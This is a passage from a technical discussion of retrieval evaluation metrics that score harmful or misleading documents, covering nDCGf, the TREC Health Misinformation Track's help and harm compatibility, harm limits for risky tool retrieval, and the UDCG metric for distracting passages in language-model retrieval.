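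| A, B, H | 2.76 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| H, A, B | −0.11 | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| H | −3.00 | 0.00 | −0.70 | −0.16 | 0.00 |

Returning nothing scores 0.41 on nDCGf and the ranking H, A, B scores 0.40, so putting the harmful page first is slightly worse than returning an empty list, even with both good pages below it. Placing H third is much better than returning nothing, because A and B come first and the rank discount halves H's penalty of 3, though a large enough penalty would remove this advantage.

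An empty list scores $-W_{k,f}/(I_{k,f}-W_{k,f})$, and any list that scores below this does more harm than good by the chosen gains. The empty list's score rises as the pool contains more harmful material relative to good material, so Carmel and colleagues suggest using it to measure how difficult a query is to filter. For a query with only N and H, an empty list scores 1 and a list with H alone scores 0. If every document in the pool is neutral, the worst and best sums are both zero, and nDCGf is defined as 0 whatever the system returns.

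When a pool contains no harmful documents, nDCGf equals nDCG, so a team can still compare its results on such queries with published scores. This weakens the case for keeping nDCG unchanged.

On the other queries the scores are harder to interpret, because a harmful document in the pool stretches the scale even if no system returns it. A list containing only B scores 0.47 if the pool has no harmful document, 0.69 if it includes H at −3, and 0.84 if H is at −10. A high nDCGf can therefore mean a good list, or a mediocre list for a query where much worse was possible. It helps to report the empty list's score too, which is 0.70 in the last case. The stretched scale also makes the order of the good pages matter less to the average on queries with harmful pages in the pool.

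For any single query, min-max normalisation and nDCGf rank systems in the same order, because both rescale the same sum. The order can differ when scores are averaged over many queries, because one out-of-bounds score can outweigh several ordinary ones. The two metrics give identical scores if the pool has at least *k* documents that aren't harmful and at least *k* that aren't useful. The four-document example meets both conditions at a cutoff of 2 but fails the second at 3, because only N and H aren't useful.

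### Rewarding a system for stopping early

A metric can also give systems credit for leaving documents out without using negative gains. Liu, Moffat and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2016, called "quit while ahead", and *Less is More* (2020) used it to evaluate a system that answers questions about products from customer reviews. The scorer adds an imaginary document to the end of the list. With yes-or-no labels, its gain is the share of the query's relevant documents that the system returned, or 1 if the query has no relevant documents. Each useless result pushes the imaginary document further down and lowers the score.

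If a query has three relevant documents, a system that returns only those three gets a perfect score, and one that adds two irrelevant documents below them gets 0.97. If the query has no relevant documents, returning nothing scores 1.00 and returning one bad page scores 0.63. This removes two of the gaps in nDCG, because extra documents at the bottom now lower the score and a system gets credit for returning nothing when it should. But the metric still penalizes N and H equally.

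Carmel and colleagues also object that the method scores only whole lists, not the top *k*, and that adding negative gains removes the bounds on its score. They add that, with graded labels, a system can raise its score by dropping a slightly useful document so that the final document moves up.

A system that never answers can score well on average under any metric that rewards silence, if most of the test questions have no good answer. *Less is More* avoids this by combining the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A system that never answers gets 0 on the answerable questions and so 0 overall. A team using nDCGf could report the two groups separately for the same reason.

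### Tests on reviews, answers and web pages

Carmel and colleagues tested nDCGf on three collections. The largest had 6.4 million customer reviews of 660,000 products, and human experts had marked 21% of the reviews as spam. The task was to rank each product's reviews by how many people had voted them helpful and to drop the spam. The second collection was their set of 61,000 answers to product questions, a quarter of them forbidden. The third consisted of results from TREC's web-search tracks of 2010 to 2014, with 44 to 62 systems a year. A forbidden document had a gain of −10 in all three collections, while the best reviews and answers had a gain of 2 and the best web pages 4. The metric allows several levels of harm, but the experiments used only one.

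They began by counting how often min-max normalisation gave a score below 0 or above 1. With a ranker trained to drop bad documents and a cutoff of 3, this happened for 15.3% of the products and 6.7% of the questions. Most of these scores were above 1, probably because the ranker had dropped so many forbidden documents that its list scored higher than the best full ordering. On the web tracks, with a cutoff of 300, the share rose from 9.2% in 2011 to 25.3% in 2014.

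At cutoffs of 50 or less, no web-track query had a score out of bounds. The judged pools averaged about 320 pages, so a cutoff of 300 covers nearly the whole pool, which few search evaluations do. Min-max normalisation is good enough for a test that scores ten results from a large pool. nDCGf is the safer choice for an assistant that picks from a handful of retrieved passages, because that task is closer to the product-review case.

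The web-track systems did not filter their results, so Carmel and colleagues simulated filtering. They removed all unjudged pages from each system's results, then treated every judged page that the system had not returned as filtered out. This gave a system that happened to miss a spam page as much credit as one that would have recognised it as spam.

They ran three statistical tests on these results, with a cutoff of 500. To test stability, they repeatedly drew random subsets of the queries and counted how often a subset put a pair of systems in the wrong order. To test sensitivity, they resampled the queries 1,000 times to see how often a metric could distinguish two systems with confidence. On these two tests, nDCGf and min-max normalisation performed about equally well, and both beat plain division by the ideal sum.

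The third test measured reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences between systems:

$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}+\left(\sigma^2_{\text{query}}+\sigma^2_{\text{system:query}}\right)/n}$$

Two of the variances measure how much scores vary between systems and between queries. The third measures how much they vary because particular systems do unusually well or badly on particular queries. The number of queries is *n*. On this test nDCGf did significantly better than min-max normalisation, which in turn did much better than plain division. This is expected from the formulas, because a metric that sometimes produces extreme scores for individual queries has large query variances, which lower $\Phi$.

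The "nDCG" in the three tests counts forbidden pages as −10 and normalises by plain division, whereas ordinary nDCG sets those pages to zero. All three metrics start from the same signed sum and differ only in how they normalise it. The tests are therefore good evidence that nDCGf is the best of the three ways to normalise a signed sum, but they don't show that a signed sum is better than ordinary nDCG. Gienapp and colleagues did compare a signed version with setting negative labels to zero, and their result favours the signed version.

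None of these tests checks whether a low score predicts harm. A metric that ranked systems by the average length of the pages they return could also be stable, sensitive and reliable. To find out whether nDCGf tracks harm, someone would have to give people or assistants lists with different scores and see whether the lower-scoring lists lead to worse decisions or answers. Also, the forbidden reviews and many of the forbidden web pages are spam, which is not the kind of document that matters most for safety.

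### Training a ranker on the signed score

Carmel and colleagues also trained models to rank and filter at the same time. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to score each review or answer. The system dropped every document that scored below a threshold, which they chose to maximise nDCGf on a separate set of queries. They compared several training methods with three simple alternatives: showing nothing, ranking without filtering, and filtering but showing the remaining documents in random order. The last row for each collection gives their best method.

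| Collection and method | nDCG@3, forbidden at 0 | nDCGf@3 | Forbidden among top 3 | Good documents dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: show nothing | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0% | 100% |
| Reviews: rank only | 0.39 | 0.59 | 25.6% | 0% |
| Reviews: filter only | 0.31 | 0.76 | 5.5% | 19.6% |
| Reviews: rank and filter | 0.33 | 0.78 | 4.6% | 21.7% |
| Answers: show nothing | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers: rank only | 0.79 | 0.72 | 24.5% | 0% |
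| Answers: filter only | 0.71 | 0.74 | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| Answers: rank and filter | 0.74 | 0.76 | 17.1% | 6.7% |

In both collections, the ranker that filters nothing scores highest on ordinary nDCG. A team that chose its ranker by that score would put forbidden documents in about a quarter of the top three places. The combined model scores highest on nDCGf, and choosing it reduces the share of forbidden reviews from about one in four to one in twenty. The improvement is much smaller for the collection of answers, where one result in six is still forbidden.

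Filtering alone gets most of the improvement, partly because a third of the products have a single review and about half of the questions have a single answer, which leaves nothing to rank. This gives some support for working on the filter first. But the filter-only system also depends on the signed metric, because Carmel and colleagues chose its threshold by nDCGf too. The signed score determined how many good documents the filter could remove to catch another bad one. With separate error rates, the developer has to decide that trade-off.

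The trade-off it chose for reviews is debatable. The best model drops more than a fifth of the good reviews and leaves 23% of the products with none. Showing no reviews for any product scores 0.61, while ranking them all scores 0.59, and few shoppers would agree with that order. Min-max normalisation reverses it, giving 0.479 for showing none and 0.485 for ranking them all. On the answers, however, this normalisation gives the system that shows nothing an average of −0.27, which is below the metric's supposed minimum.

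The preference for an empty page comes largely from the penalty of −10 and from the 83% of reviews that had no helpful votes and so earned little or nothing. Carmel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of gains has "a huge effect" on ranking and filtering, and leave finding the right values as an open problem. They also suggest that a very small negative gain for irrelevant documents would discourage systems from padding their results.

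Methods built to optimise ordinary nDCG may not work for a signed version. LambdaRank, for example, learns by comparing pairs of documents for the same query. On the answers, it filtered out almost nothing and scored 0.70 on nDCGf, less than the ranker with no filter. Half of the questions had only one answer, so they gave it no pairs to learn from. Comparing two answers can also show which is better without showing whether either is fit to display. When Carmel and colleagues added a second training objective that judged each answer on its own, the score rose to 0.76, almost level with their best model.

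## The case for scoring help and harm separately

A signed metric needs a number for how bad a harmful document is, and that number can determine which list scores higher. In the four-document example, A on its own has a discounted sum of 3.00, while A, B, H has 4.26 minus half of H's penalty. The longer list scores higher if the penalty is 2, and the shorter one does if it is 3. The right ranking depends on whether B's help is worth H's harm to the person searching, which can't be determined from the discount or the normalisation.

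Supporters of two scores argue that help and harm have no common unit. Combining them into a single number therefore requires an exchange rate, which an engineer often chooses while filling in a table of gains. With two numbers, whoever is responsible for the system has to say openly how much harm they will accept for how much help.

The argument for separate scores is weaker for misleading documents than for dangerous ones. A page about a herbal remedy matters mainly because of the decisions its readers make, so a researcher could in principle measure both its help and its harm by counting right and wrong decisions. This doesn't work for a page that helps one person hurt others, because the help and the harm go to different people. Even so, the best-developed attempt at separate scores concerns misleading pages.

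### The TREC Health Misinformation Track

TREC ran a health track from 2019 to 2022 (called the Decision Track in 2019). Research groups submitted ranked lists of pages for questions such as whether to put ice on a burn. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker treat pages with incorrect information as harmful "and not merely non-relevant". In 2021 they set 50 questions, half about treatments that help and half about ones that don't, and the groups searched more than a billion web pages. Assessors had time for only 35 of the questions. They found no harmful pages for three of those, so the results cover 32.

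Assessors judged how useful each page was, whether it supported or discouraged the treatment, and how credible it was. They were told not to consult the right answer. The organisers then compared each page's stance on the treatment with that answer and ranked the possible combinations of labels from 12 (most preferred) to −3 (least preferred).

| Preference value | Kind of page |
|---|---|
| 12 to 7 | Takes the right position; the most credible pages come first, and the more useful page wins a tie |
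| 6 to 1 | Takes no position, or nobody judged it; same order as above |
| 0 | Of no use for the question |
| −1 | Takes the wrong position, and its credibility is low or unknown |
| −2 | Takes the wrong position and is fairly credible |
| −3 | Takes the wrong position and is highly credible |

Readers are more likely to believe a credible page, so credibility makes a correct page better and an incorrect page worse. Document N in the example corresponds to a page worth 0, though a page that takes no side can be worth up to 6.

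Clarke and colleagues give two reasons for not using these values as gains in nDCG, though they call the idea "tempting". Ordinary nDCG would ignore the incorrect information, which they consider critical. The values also show only which page assessors should prefer, not by how much.

The scale reaches 12 only because twelve combinations of labels fall above zero, and it stops at −3 because the organisers did not separate useful from very useful pages below zero. If these values were used as gains, one ideal page would cancel four of the most convincing wrong pages at the same rank, though nobody chose that ratio. A signed metric such as nDCGf would resolve the first objection but not the second.

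### How compatibility works

The track replaced nDCG with compatibility, a measure that doesn't need gains. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) starts from documents sorted into levels. An ideal list contains every document from the top level, in any order, then every document from the next level, and so on. Compatibility is the similarity between a system's list and the ideal list most like it.

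To measure similarity, they use rank-biased overlap. At each depth $i$, this takes the number of documents that the top $i$ places of both lists have in common and divides it by $i$. It then averages these shares, giving less weight to greater depths:

$$\text{similarity}=(1-p)\left(\frac{c_1}{1}+p\,\frac{c_2}{2}+p^2\,\frac{c_3}{3}+\cdots\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of documents in common at depth $i$, and $p$, between 0 and 1, represents the searcher's patience. A larger $p$ gives more weight to documents far down the list.

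The track computes compatibility twice, once with the helpful pages as the ideal ranking and once with the harmful pages, the most harmful first. A good system's ranking resembles the first ideal and not the second. In the four-document example, the helpful ideal is A, B and the harmful ideal is H alone. The scores below use $p = 0.80$, the value that Clarke and colleagues matched to nDCG@3.

| List, top result first | Help | Harm | Help minus harm |
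|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.605 | 0 | 0.605 |
| A, N, B | 0.525 | 0 | 0.525 |
| A, B, H | 0.605 | 0.122 | 0.482 |
| N, A, B | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H, A, B | 0.325 | 0.402 | −0.078 |
| H | 0 | 0.402 | −0.402 |

The perfect list scores only 0.605 because the ideal list has just two documents, so nothing can match at greater depths. The lists [A, B] and [A, B, H] have the same help score and the same ordinary nDCG, but their harm scores differ. The harm scores of [N, A, B] and [H, A, B] also differ.

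When it scores only help, compatibility behaves much like nDCG. Clarke and colleagues computed both from the same grades for 42 systems in a TREC track on conversational search. The two measures ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Most of the benefit to the health track therefore came from adding a separate score for harm. A team that wants to keep nDCG could also compute it twice, first assigning gain to helpful pages and then to harmful ones.

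Compatibility can also use direct comparisons between documents. Assessors had given the top grade to 55 passages about which foods are high in iron, though some were plainly better than others when read side by side. Clarke and colleagues paid about $3,900 for some 15,000 comparisons, on top of the cost of the original grading.

### More relevance, more harm

Seven groups submitted 71 runs in 2021. Automatic runs could use only the question or a short query, while manual runs could also use the right answer. The table gives average compatibility for a few of them.

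| Run | Type | Help | Harm | Help minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baselineBM25 | automatic | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |
| mt5 | automatic | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| mdt5 | automatic | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.034 |
| all_use_sup_cre | automatic | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.042 |
| WatSAE-BM25 | automatic | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| watgoog | automatic | 0.006 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
| vera_mt5_0.5 | manual | 0.297 | 0.038 | 0.259 |

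The baseline, a standard keyword search, resembled the harmful ideal more than the helpful one. The mt5 run reordered keyword results with a language model that judges relevance. This raised help by 60% and harm by about 6%. Of all the automatic runs, mdt5 scored highest on both help and harm. Misleading pages are on topic, so a better judge of relevance tends to promote them along with the good ones.

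WatSAE-BM25 used keyword search over a curated collection meant to contain credible health pages. It improved on the baseline for both help and harm, though it removed only about 15% of the harm. This is a point in favour of filtering pages before searching them.

The best manual runs averaged about 0.298 for help and 0.040 for harm. The group behind them rewrote each question to agree with the known answer, then reranked the pages partly by the position they took. These runs show that the collection held enough good pages for a much better list, but a deployed search engine doesn't get the answer in advance. In 2022 the organisers withheld the answers until after the evaluation, and the best automatic run scored 0.350 for help and 0.089 for harm on a new set of questions.

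*University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021) reports 13 runs, all of which beat the median on nDCG. They also beat it on a version of nDCG in which only useful, correct and credible pages earned gain, scoring between 0.44 and 0.51 against a median of 0.33. Yet all 13 were worse than the median on harm, at 0.083 to 0.149 against 0.075, which a developer who looked only at nDCG would have missed.

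A low harm score can be just as misleading. The 2020 *Results* from NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, include a run with a harm score of only 0.008 but a help score of 0.059, which means it left out most of the good pages as well.

### Subtracting the two scores

Separate help and harm scores don't always determine which system is better. A run with more help and no more harm than another is better. But for 12 of the 41 automatic runs in 2021, no other run was at least as good on both scores and better on one. These 12 range from watgoog, which retrieved almost nothing, to mdt5. Choosing among them requires deciding how much weight to give harm relative to help.

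The organisers made that choice by subtracting harm from help. Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, name help minus harm as the primary measure, and the 2021 results already list runs in that order. The organisers had rejected gains but still adopted a signed score. In the four-document example, help minus harm puts the seven lists in the same order as nDCGf with H at −3, except that the lists (A, B, H) and (N, A, B) swap places.

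Subtraction also reintroduces an exchange rate between help and harm. In the example, putting the most harmful page, H, at rank one lowers the score by 0.402, exactly as much as putting the most helpful page there raises it. The penalty would be the same whether H was slightly out of date or likely to kill someone, because compatibility uses only the order of the documents.

Subtracting harm from help also hides the trade-off that the two scores were meant to show. The mt5 and all_use_sup_cre runs have almost the same difference, at 0.043 and 0.042, but mt5 scores 42% higher on help and 61% higher on harm. A hospital and a general search engine might reasonably choose differently between them. In *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*, Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022), who submitted all_use_sup_cre, used this difference to rank it second among the automatic runs.

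The watgoog run beat the baseline on the difference between help and harm (−0.016 to −0.022), although, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it had retrieved neither helpful nor harmful information. An empty list would score zero, which is higher than both and higher than 19 of the 41 automatic runs. It may be right to rank an empty list above a system whose results resemble the harmful ideal more than the helpful one, but that ranking depends on giving harm and help the same weight.

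### Whether ranking scores allow subtraction

Researchers also disagree about which arithmetic operations are valid for ranking scores. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a central paper in this dispute, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr argue that subtraction and averaging require an interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured.

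Reciprocal rank is the usual counterexample. It scores a list 1 if the first relevant result is at rank one, 0.5 if at rank two, and 0 if there is none. Moving the first relevant result from rank one to rank two therefore lowers the score as much as going from rank two to no relevant result at all. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, suggest fixing this by listing every possible ranking, sorting the rankings by the metric, and using each ranking's position in that order as its new score.

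*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) defends the existing metrics, including nDCG, arguing that the steps between scores can be uneven as long as each value has a justification outside the metric. For example, a university might pay its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, and nobody hesitates to average those salaries. Similarly, if a survey found that users valued a list at 1 cent when the first good result was in first place, half a cent when it was in second and a third of a cent when it was in third, reciprocal rank would be a sound measure for those users.

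Ferrante and colleagues reply that a good reason for the numbers doesn't make the steps between them equal, so the averages remain illegitimate. They apply this even to the salaries, which is hard to accept when the university does pay the total. Their objection to metrics that depend on the number of relevant documents is more troublesome. They argue that such metrics use a different scale for each query, so averaging across queries is like mixing length and mass. The same objection would apply to nDCGf, whose scale changes with the harmful documents in the pool.

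The two positions lead to much the same conclusion about help minus harm. Ferrante and colleagues count a statement as meaningful only if it stays true when the units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Even if help and harm are both perfect interval scales, each has its own unit, so doubling every harm score doesn't change what the scores measure. But doubling them moves mt5 from slightly ahead of all_use_sup_cre to clearly behind it, with help minus harm at −0.111 for mt5 and −0.053 for all_use_sup_cre.

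Moffat would allow the subtraction if someone could justify treating a point of harm as equal to a point of help. Neither track overview offers a justification. One of Moffat's examples is the signed scale conference referees use to grade papers, from −3 (strong reject) to +3 (strong accept). The organisers may average those grades if they set the values before seeing which papers would win and can defend the principles behind them. A signed metric for harmful documents could meet the same standard, though it would be harder to defend.

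Comparing rankings directly avoids the question of scales. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticises reducing a system's performance to one number and instead records which of two rankings a user would prefer. But its preferences depend on how much effort a user needs to find relevant items, so the rankings A, B and A, B, H would still tie unless someone added a preference about harm.

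### Separate ratings at Google

Google's human raters already give pages two ratings, Page Quality and Needs Met. Harmful pages should generally get the lowest Page Quality rating. In Google's *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025), the part on the lowest-quality pages covers harm to individuals, harm to groups and "harmfully misleading information". Needs Met reflects how useful and satisfying a result is for users, according to Zyppy's *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*, a guide for website owners.

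This arrangement seems to be current. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that the September 2025 revision was minor and left the overall guidance unchanged. *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on the search-marketing blog TheGuideX, says that edition was still in force in April 2026.

Google uses raters' scores to evaluate its ranking systems, and the scores don't directly influence search results, according to Google's *Search quality rater guidelines update* (2023). Separate scales let a rater record that a page is harmful without offsetting that against its usefulness, though Google could still combine the two scores later.

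### A risk rate beside nDCG

The case for a second score is more pressing for assistants that can act as well as answer. These assistants retrieve tools, such as functions that delete files or move money, and then choose which to run. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 6,108 tools on a five-level risk scale, from read-only functions to ones that could cause large-scale harm. Alongside nDCG@5, they report the share of the top five tools at level 3 or above, and a stricter rate for level 4 or above.

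They tested several versions of a reranker on 1,000 requests and a library of 2,032 tools. Each row after the second adds one component to the row above.

| Ranker | nDCG@5 | nDCG@5, severe-risk tools at 0 | Level 3 or above in top five | Level 4 or above in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 0.429 | 0.426 | 17.6% | 7.8% |
| Trained for relevance only | 0.558 | 0.548 | 18.8% | 9.7% |
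| Penalty for predicted risk | 0.551 | 0.552 | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Score-sharing among related tools | 0.562 | 0.565 | 14.5% | 6.2% |
| Rule filter | 0.522 | 0.535 | 7.3% | 1.9% |

Training for relevance alone raised nDCG but also increased the share of risky tools shown to the assistant, as happened with mt5 in the health track. Li and colleagues also computed a "safety-adjusted" nDCG, which gives tools at level 4 or above no gain. This score rose from 0.426 to 0.548 even though the share of those tools also rose, from 7.8% to 9.7%, because the adjustment removed the reward for showing them but added no penalty.

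The reranker scores each tool as its relevance minus λ times its predicted risk, where λ is a number the developer sets. But the evaluation measures relevance and risk separately, so the developer can see how each value of λ affects both. Without the last two components, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowered nDCG from 0.558 to 0.526 and the share of risky tools from 18.8% to 10.0%.

A risk rate is also easier to understand than compatibility with harmful results. At 18.8%, a list of five tools contains almost one risky tool on average, and at 7.3%, about one in every three lists. But the rate's accuracy depends on the labels. Three language models did most of the labelling, and a human expert who checked 150 tools gave the same level for 60% of them and a level within one step for 77%. Where the levels differed by more than one step, the expert mostly judged the tool riskier.

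### Harm as a limit

A team can set a limit on harm and choose the most helpful system below it, instead of giving harm a weight. With a harm limit of 0.10, the most helpful automatic run from 2021 is all_use_sup_cre, with a help score of 0.137, but other limits lead to different choices.

| Harm must stay below | Most helpful automatic run | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | watmed | 0.022 | 0.034 |
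| 0.08 | use_rob_cred | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | all_use_sup_cre | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| 0.125 | WatSAE-BM25 | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| 0.16 | mt5 | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| no limit | mdt5 | 0.203 | 0.168 |

The table shows that a stricter limit on harm reduces help. Lowering the limit from 0.16 to 0.10 reduces help by 0.058, and lowering it from 0.08 to 0.05 removes most of the help that remains. A system that returns almost nothing now wins only when every more helpful system exceeds the limit.

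A team that sets a limit on harm can also end up choosing a system that no weighted difference would rank first. WatSAE-BM25 trails both mt5 and all_use_sup_cre when harm has the same weight as help. More weight on harm favours all_use_sup_cre and less weight favours mt5, so WatSAE-BM25 does not come first at any weight. It is still the best choice for a team that can accept harm of up to 0.125.

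Limits are also partly arbitrary. With a limit of 0.10, a system at 0.101 fails and one at 0.099 passes, although an average over 32 questions can't support such a fine distinction. Reducing harm further below the limit doesn't improve a system's ranking unless the team uses harm to break ties. Few people could say what a harm compatibility of 0.10 means for a patient, so a team would find it easier to defend a limit on a simple rate, such as the share of lists with a harmful page in the top three.

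An average can also hide harm that is concentrated in some questions. By the figures in the four-document example, a system that put H first on one question in four and left it out of the rest would have an average harm score of about 0.10. Data voids could produce this pattern. To prevent it, a team could limit the harm in each list as well as the average.

The rule filter that Li and colleagues tested is a limit of this kind. It allows at most one tool at level 3 or above in the top five, unless too few other tools qualify. The filter cut the overall share of risky tools from 14.5% to 7.3%. But on requests that needed no risky tool, the share fell only from 1.5% to 1.0%, so most of the reduction came on requests that did need one. Among those, the proportion with a suitable risky tool in the top five dropped from 49% to 40%.

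## Scoring what the language model does with the documents

Filters, signed gains and separate harm scores all depend on someone's judgment of each document. When the reader is a language model, that judgment can be wrong because the model may ignore a misleading page that would have fooled a person, or take a wrong answer from an accurate page that a person would have skipped. Some researchers therefore define a document's value as its effect on the model's answer. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on this approach, calls that value "LLM-centric utility" and notes that the same document can help one model more than another. A developer can measure utility for one model or look for a measure that remains valid when the model changes.

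### The distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage without the answer tempts a model to answer anyway. They give the model a question and one passage, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it replies with anything else:

$$\mathrm{DE}(q,p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

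They call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. To test whether the score matters, they gave seven open models a passage with the right answer and then added one distractor. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor and by one point with a weak one.

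In one of their examples, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the right answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor, which a language model wrote for the test, mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* only as a popular misconception. A small model that received both passages still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A page debunking a health myth could mislead an assistant in the same way, although an assessor would label it harmless or useful.

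The same passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for that small model and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Amiraz and colleagues found that the ranking of passages by how distracting they are is largely the same across models, and conclude that distraction is mostly a property of the passage. But models with similar rankings can still differ greatly in how often they are wrong.

Better retrieval can make the problem worse. Amiraz and colleagues found irrelevant passages near the top of the results more distracting than those further down, and found that adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect in the top five. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found at least one hard distractor in the top ten for more than 60% of questions. The mt5 run in the health track had a similar problem with misleading pages.

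### How UDCG works

UDCG, or Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain, uses the distracting effect to score a whole list. Trappolini and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, which they first released in 2025. A person or a language model first decides whether each passage contains the answer. The relevance *R* is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and the passage's utility is

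$$u(q,p)=R(q,p)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)\bigr)$$

For a relevant passage, this is roughly the probability that the model finds the answer in it, and for any other passage it is the negative of the distracting effect. UDCG is therefore a signed metric, but the size of each gain comes from the model's behaviour instead of a table of grades.

The utilities of the *k* passages then go into an average, where the negative ones have a weight of 1/3:

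$$\mathrm{UDCG}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i^{+}+\frac{1}{3k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i^{-}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $u_i^{+}$ is the utility if positive and 0 otherwise, and $u_i^{-}$ is the utility if negative and 0 otherwise. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't include rank, but a trained version has separate weights for each position.

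Suppose H in the four-document example is a misleading page, and the model answers with probability 0.9 when it reads A alone, 0.6 for B, 0.05 for N and 0.9 for H. The utilities are then 0.9, 0.6, −0.05 and −0.9. For the list A, B, H, the weighted average is (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.40, and σ(0.40) ≈ 0.60.

| List, top result first | Weighted average | UDCG | nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
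| N, A, B | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| A, B, H | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| H, A, B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| A, N, H | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

UDCG distinguishes N from H but not first place from third, while nDCG does the reverse.

The penalty for H is mild. Before averaging, H subtracts 0.3, half of what B adds, so a system that replaces two neutral pages with B and H improves its score. One fully useful passage offsets three fully distracting ones. A developer can tune this exchange rate between help and harm to match how often the assistant answers correctly. For documents whose only harm is causing a wrong answer, this tuning comes close to the outside justification Moffat asks for.

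The scores in the table are close together because the weighted average can't go below −1/3 or above 1, which keeps UDCG between 0.42 and 0.73. UDCG is also unsuitable for comparing lists of different lengths. A list containing only A scores 0.71, and adding B, a useful document, lowers the score to 0.68 because B is below the average.

### Where the improvement comes from

Trappolini and colleagues show that nDCG misses differences in how much distractors reduce a model's accuracy. They gave six open models one relevant passage with either four weak or four hard distractors. nDCG was the same in both cases, but accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the hard distractors. Qwen 7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 87.8% to 78.7%. Contradictory evidence can reduce accuracy even more. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), changing a single document so that it conflicted with the right answer cut a model's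 accuracy on medical exam questions from 35% to 23%.

The main test of UDCG is whether it predicts good answers. For each question, Trappolini and colleagues drew ten random sets of five passages from the top 25 results. They sorted the sets by outcome, with right answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and checked how closely each metric reproduced that order. Across six models and five sets of questions, the average correlation was 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG. Trappolini and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 10 points, or 36%. The published correlations support the 10 points, but the relative increase is about 18%.

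Plain precision, the share of the five passages that are relevant, reached 0.58 without using information from the model. The results for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, show what each further change adds.

| Score | Change from the row above | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG | | 0.52 |
| Precision | No discount and no ideal ordering | 0.55 |
| UDCG without its negative part | Graded utility instead of yes-or-no relevance | 0.58 |
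| UDCG | Penalty for distracting passages | 0.61 |

Each change adds about 0.03, so more than two-thirds of the improvement comes from changes other than subtracting for bad documents. Removing the negative part lowers the correlation by 4% on average, with a range of 2% for Llama 8B to 9% for Qwen 7B. The test also favours any score that detects relevant passages, because an answer counts as right only if the set contains a relevant passage.

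However, the penalty can reduce wrong answers more than the correlations suggest. In a separate test, Trappolini and colleagues picked the best five of 25 passages for each question, once by relevance alone and once by utility. For Llama 70B, choosing by utility raised right answers only from 78.4% to 80.2% but cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, as the model abstained more often. Wrong answers fell by at least 40% for every model. Both methods put relevant passages first, so much of the benefit probably came from filling the remaining places with less distracting passages.

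This result is a best case, because the labels came from a judge that knew the right answers and the utilities came from the same model that then answered the questions. But it suggests that a penalty for distraction is more useful to a developer who cares about wrong answers than the 4% indicates.

### Whether position matters to a model

Järvelin and Kekäläinen discounted lower ranks because people often stop reading. A model receives all the passages at once, though a passage's position in the prompt can still affect how the model uses it. Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage through five positions among weak distractors. Qwen 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last. Moving the passage from first to last lowers nDCG from 1.00 to 0.39.

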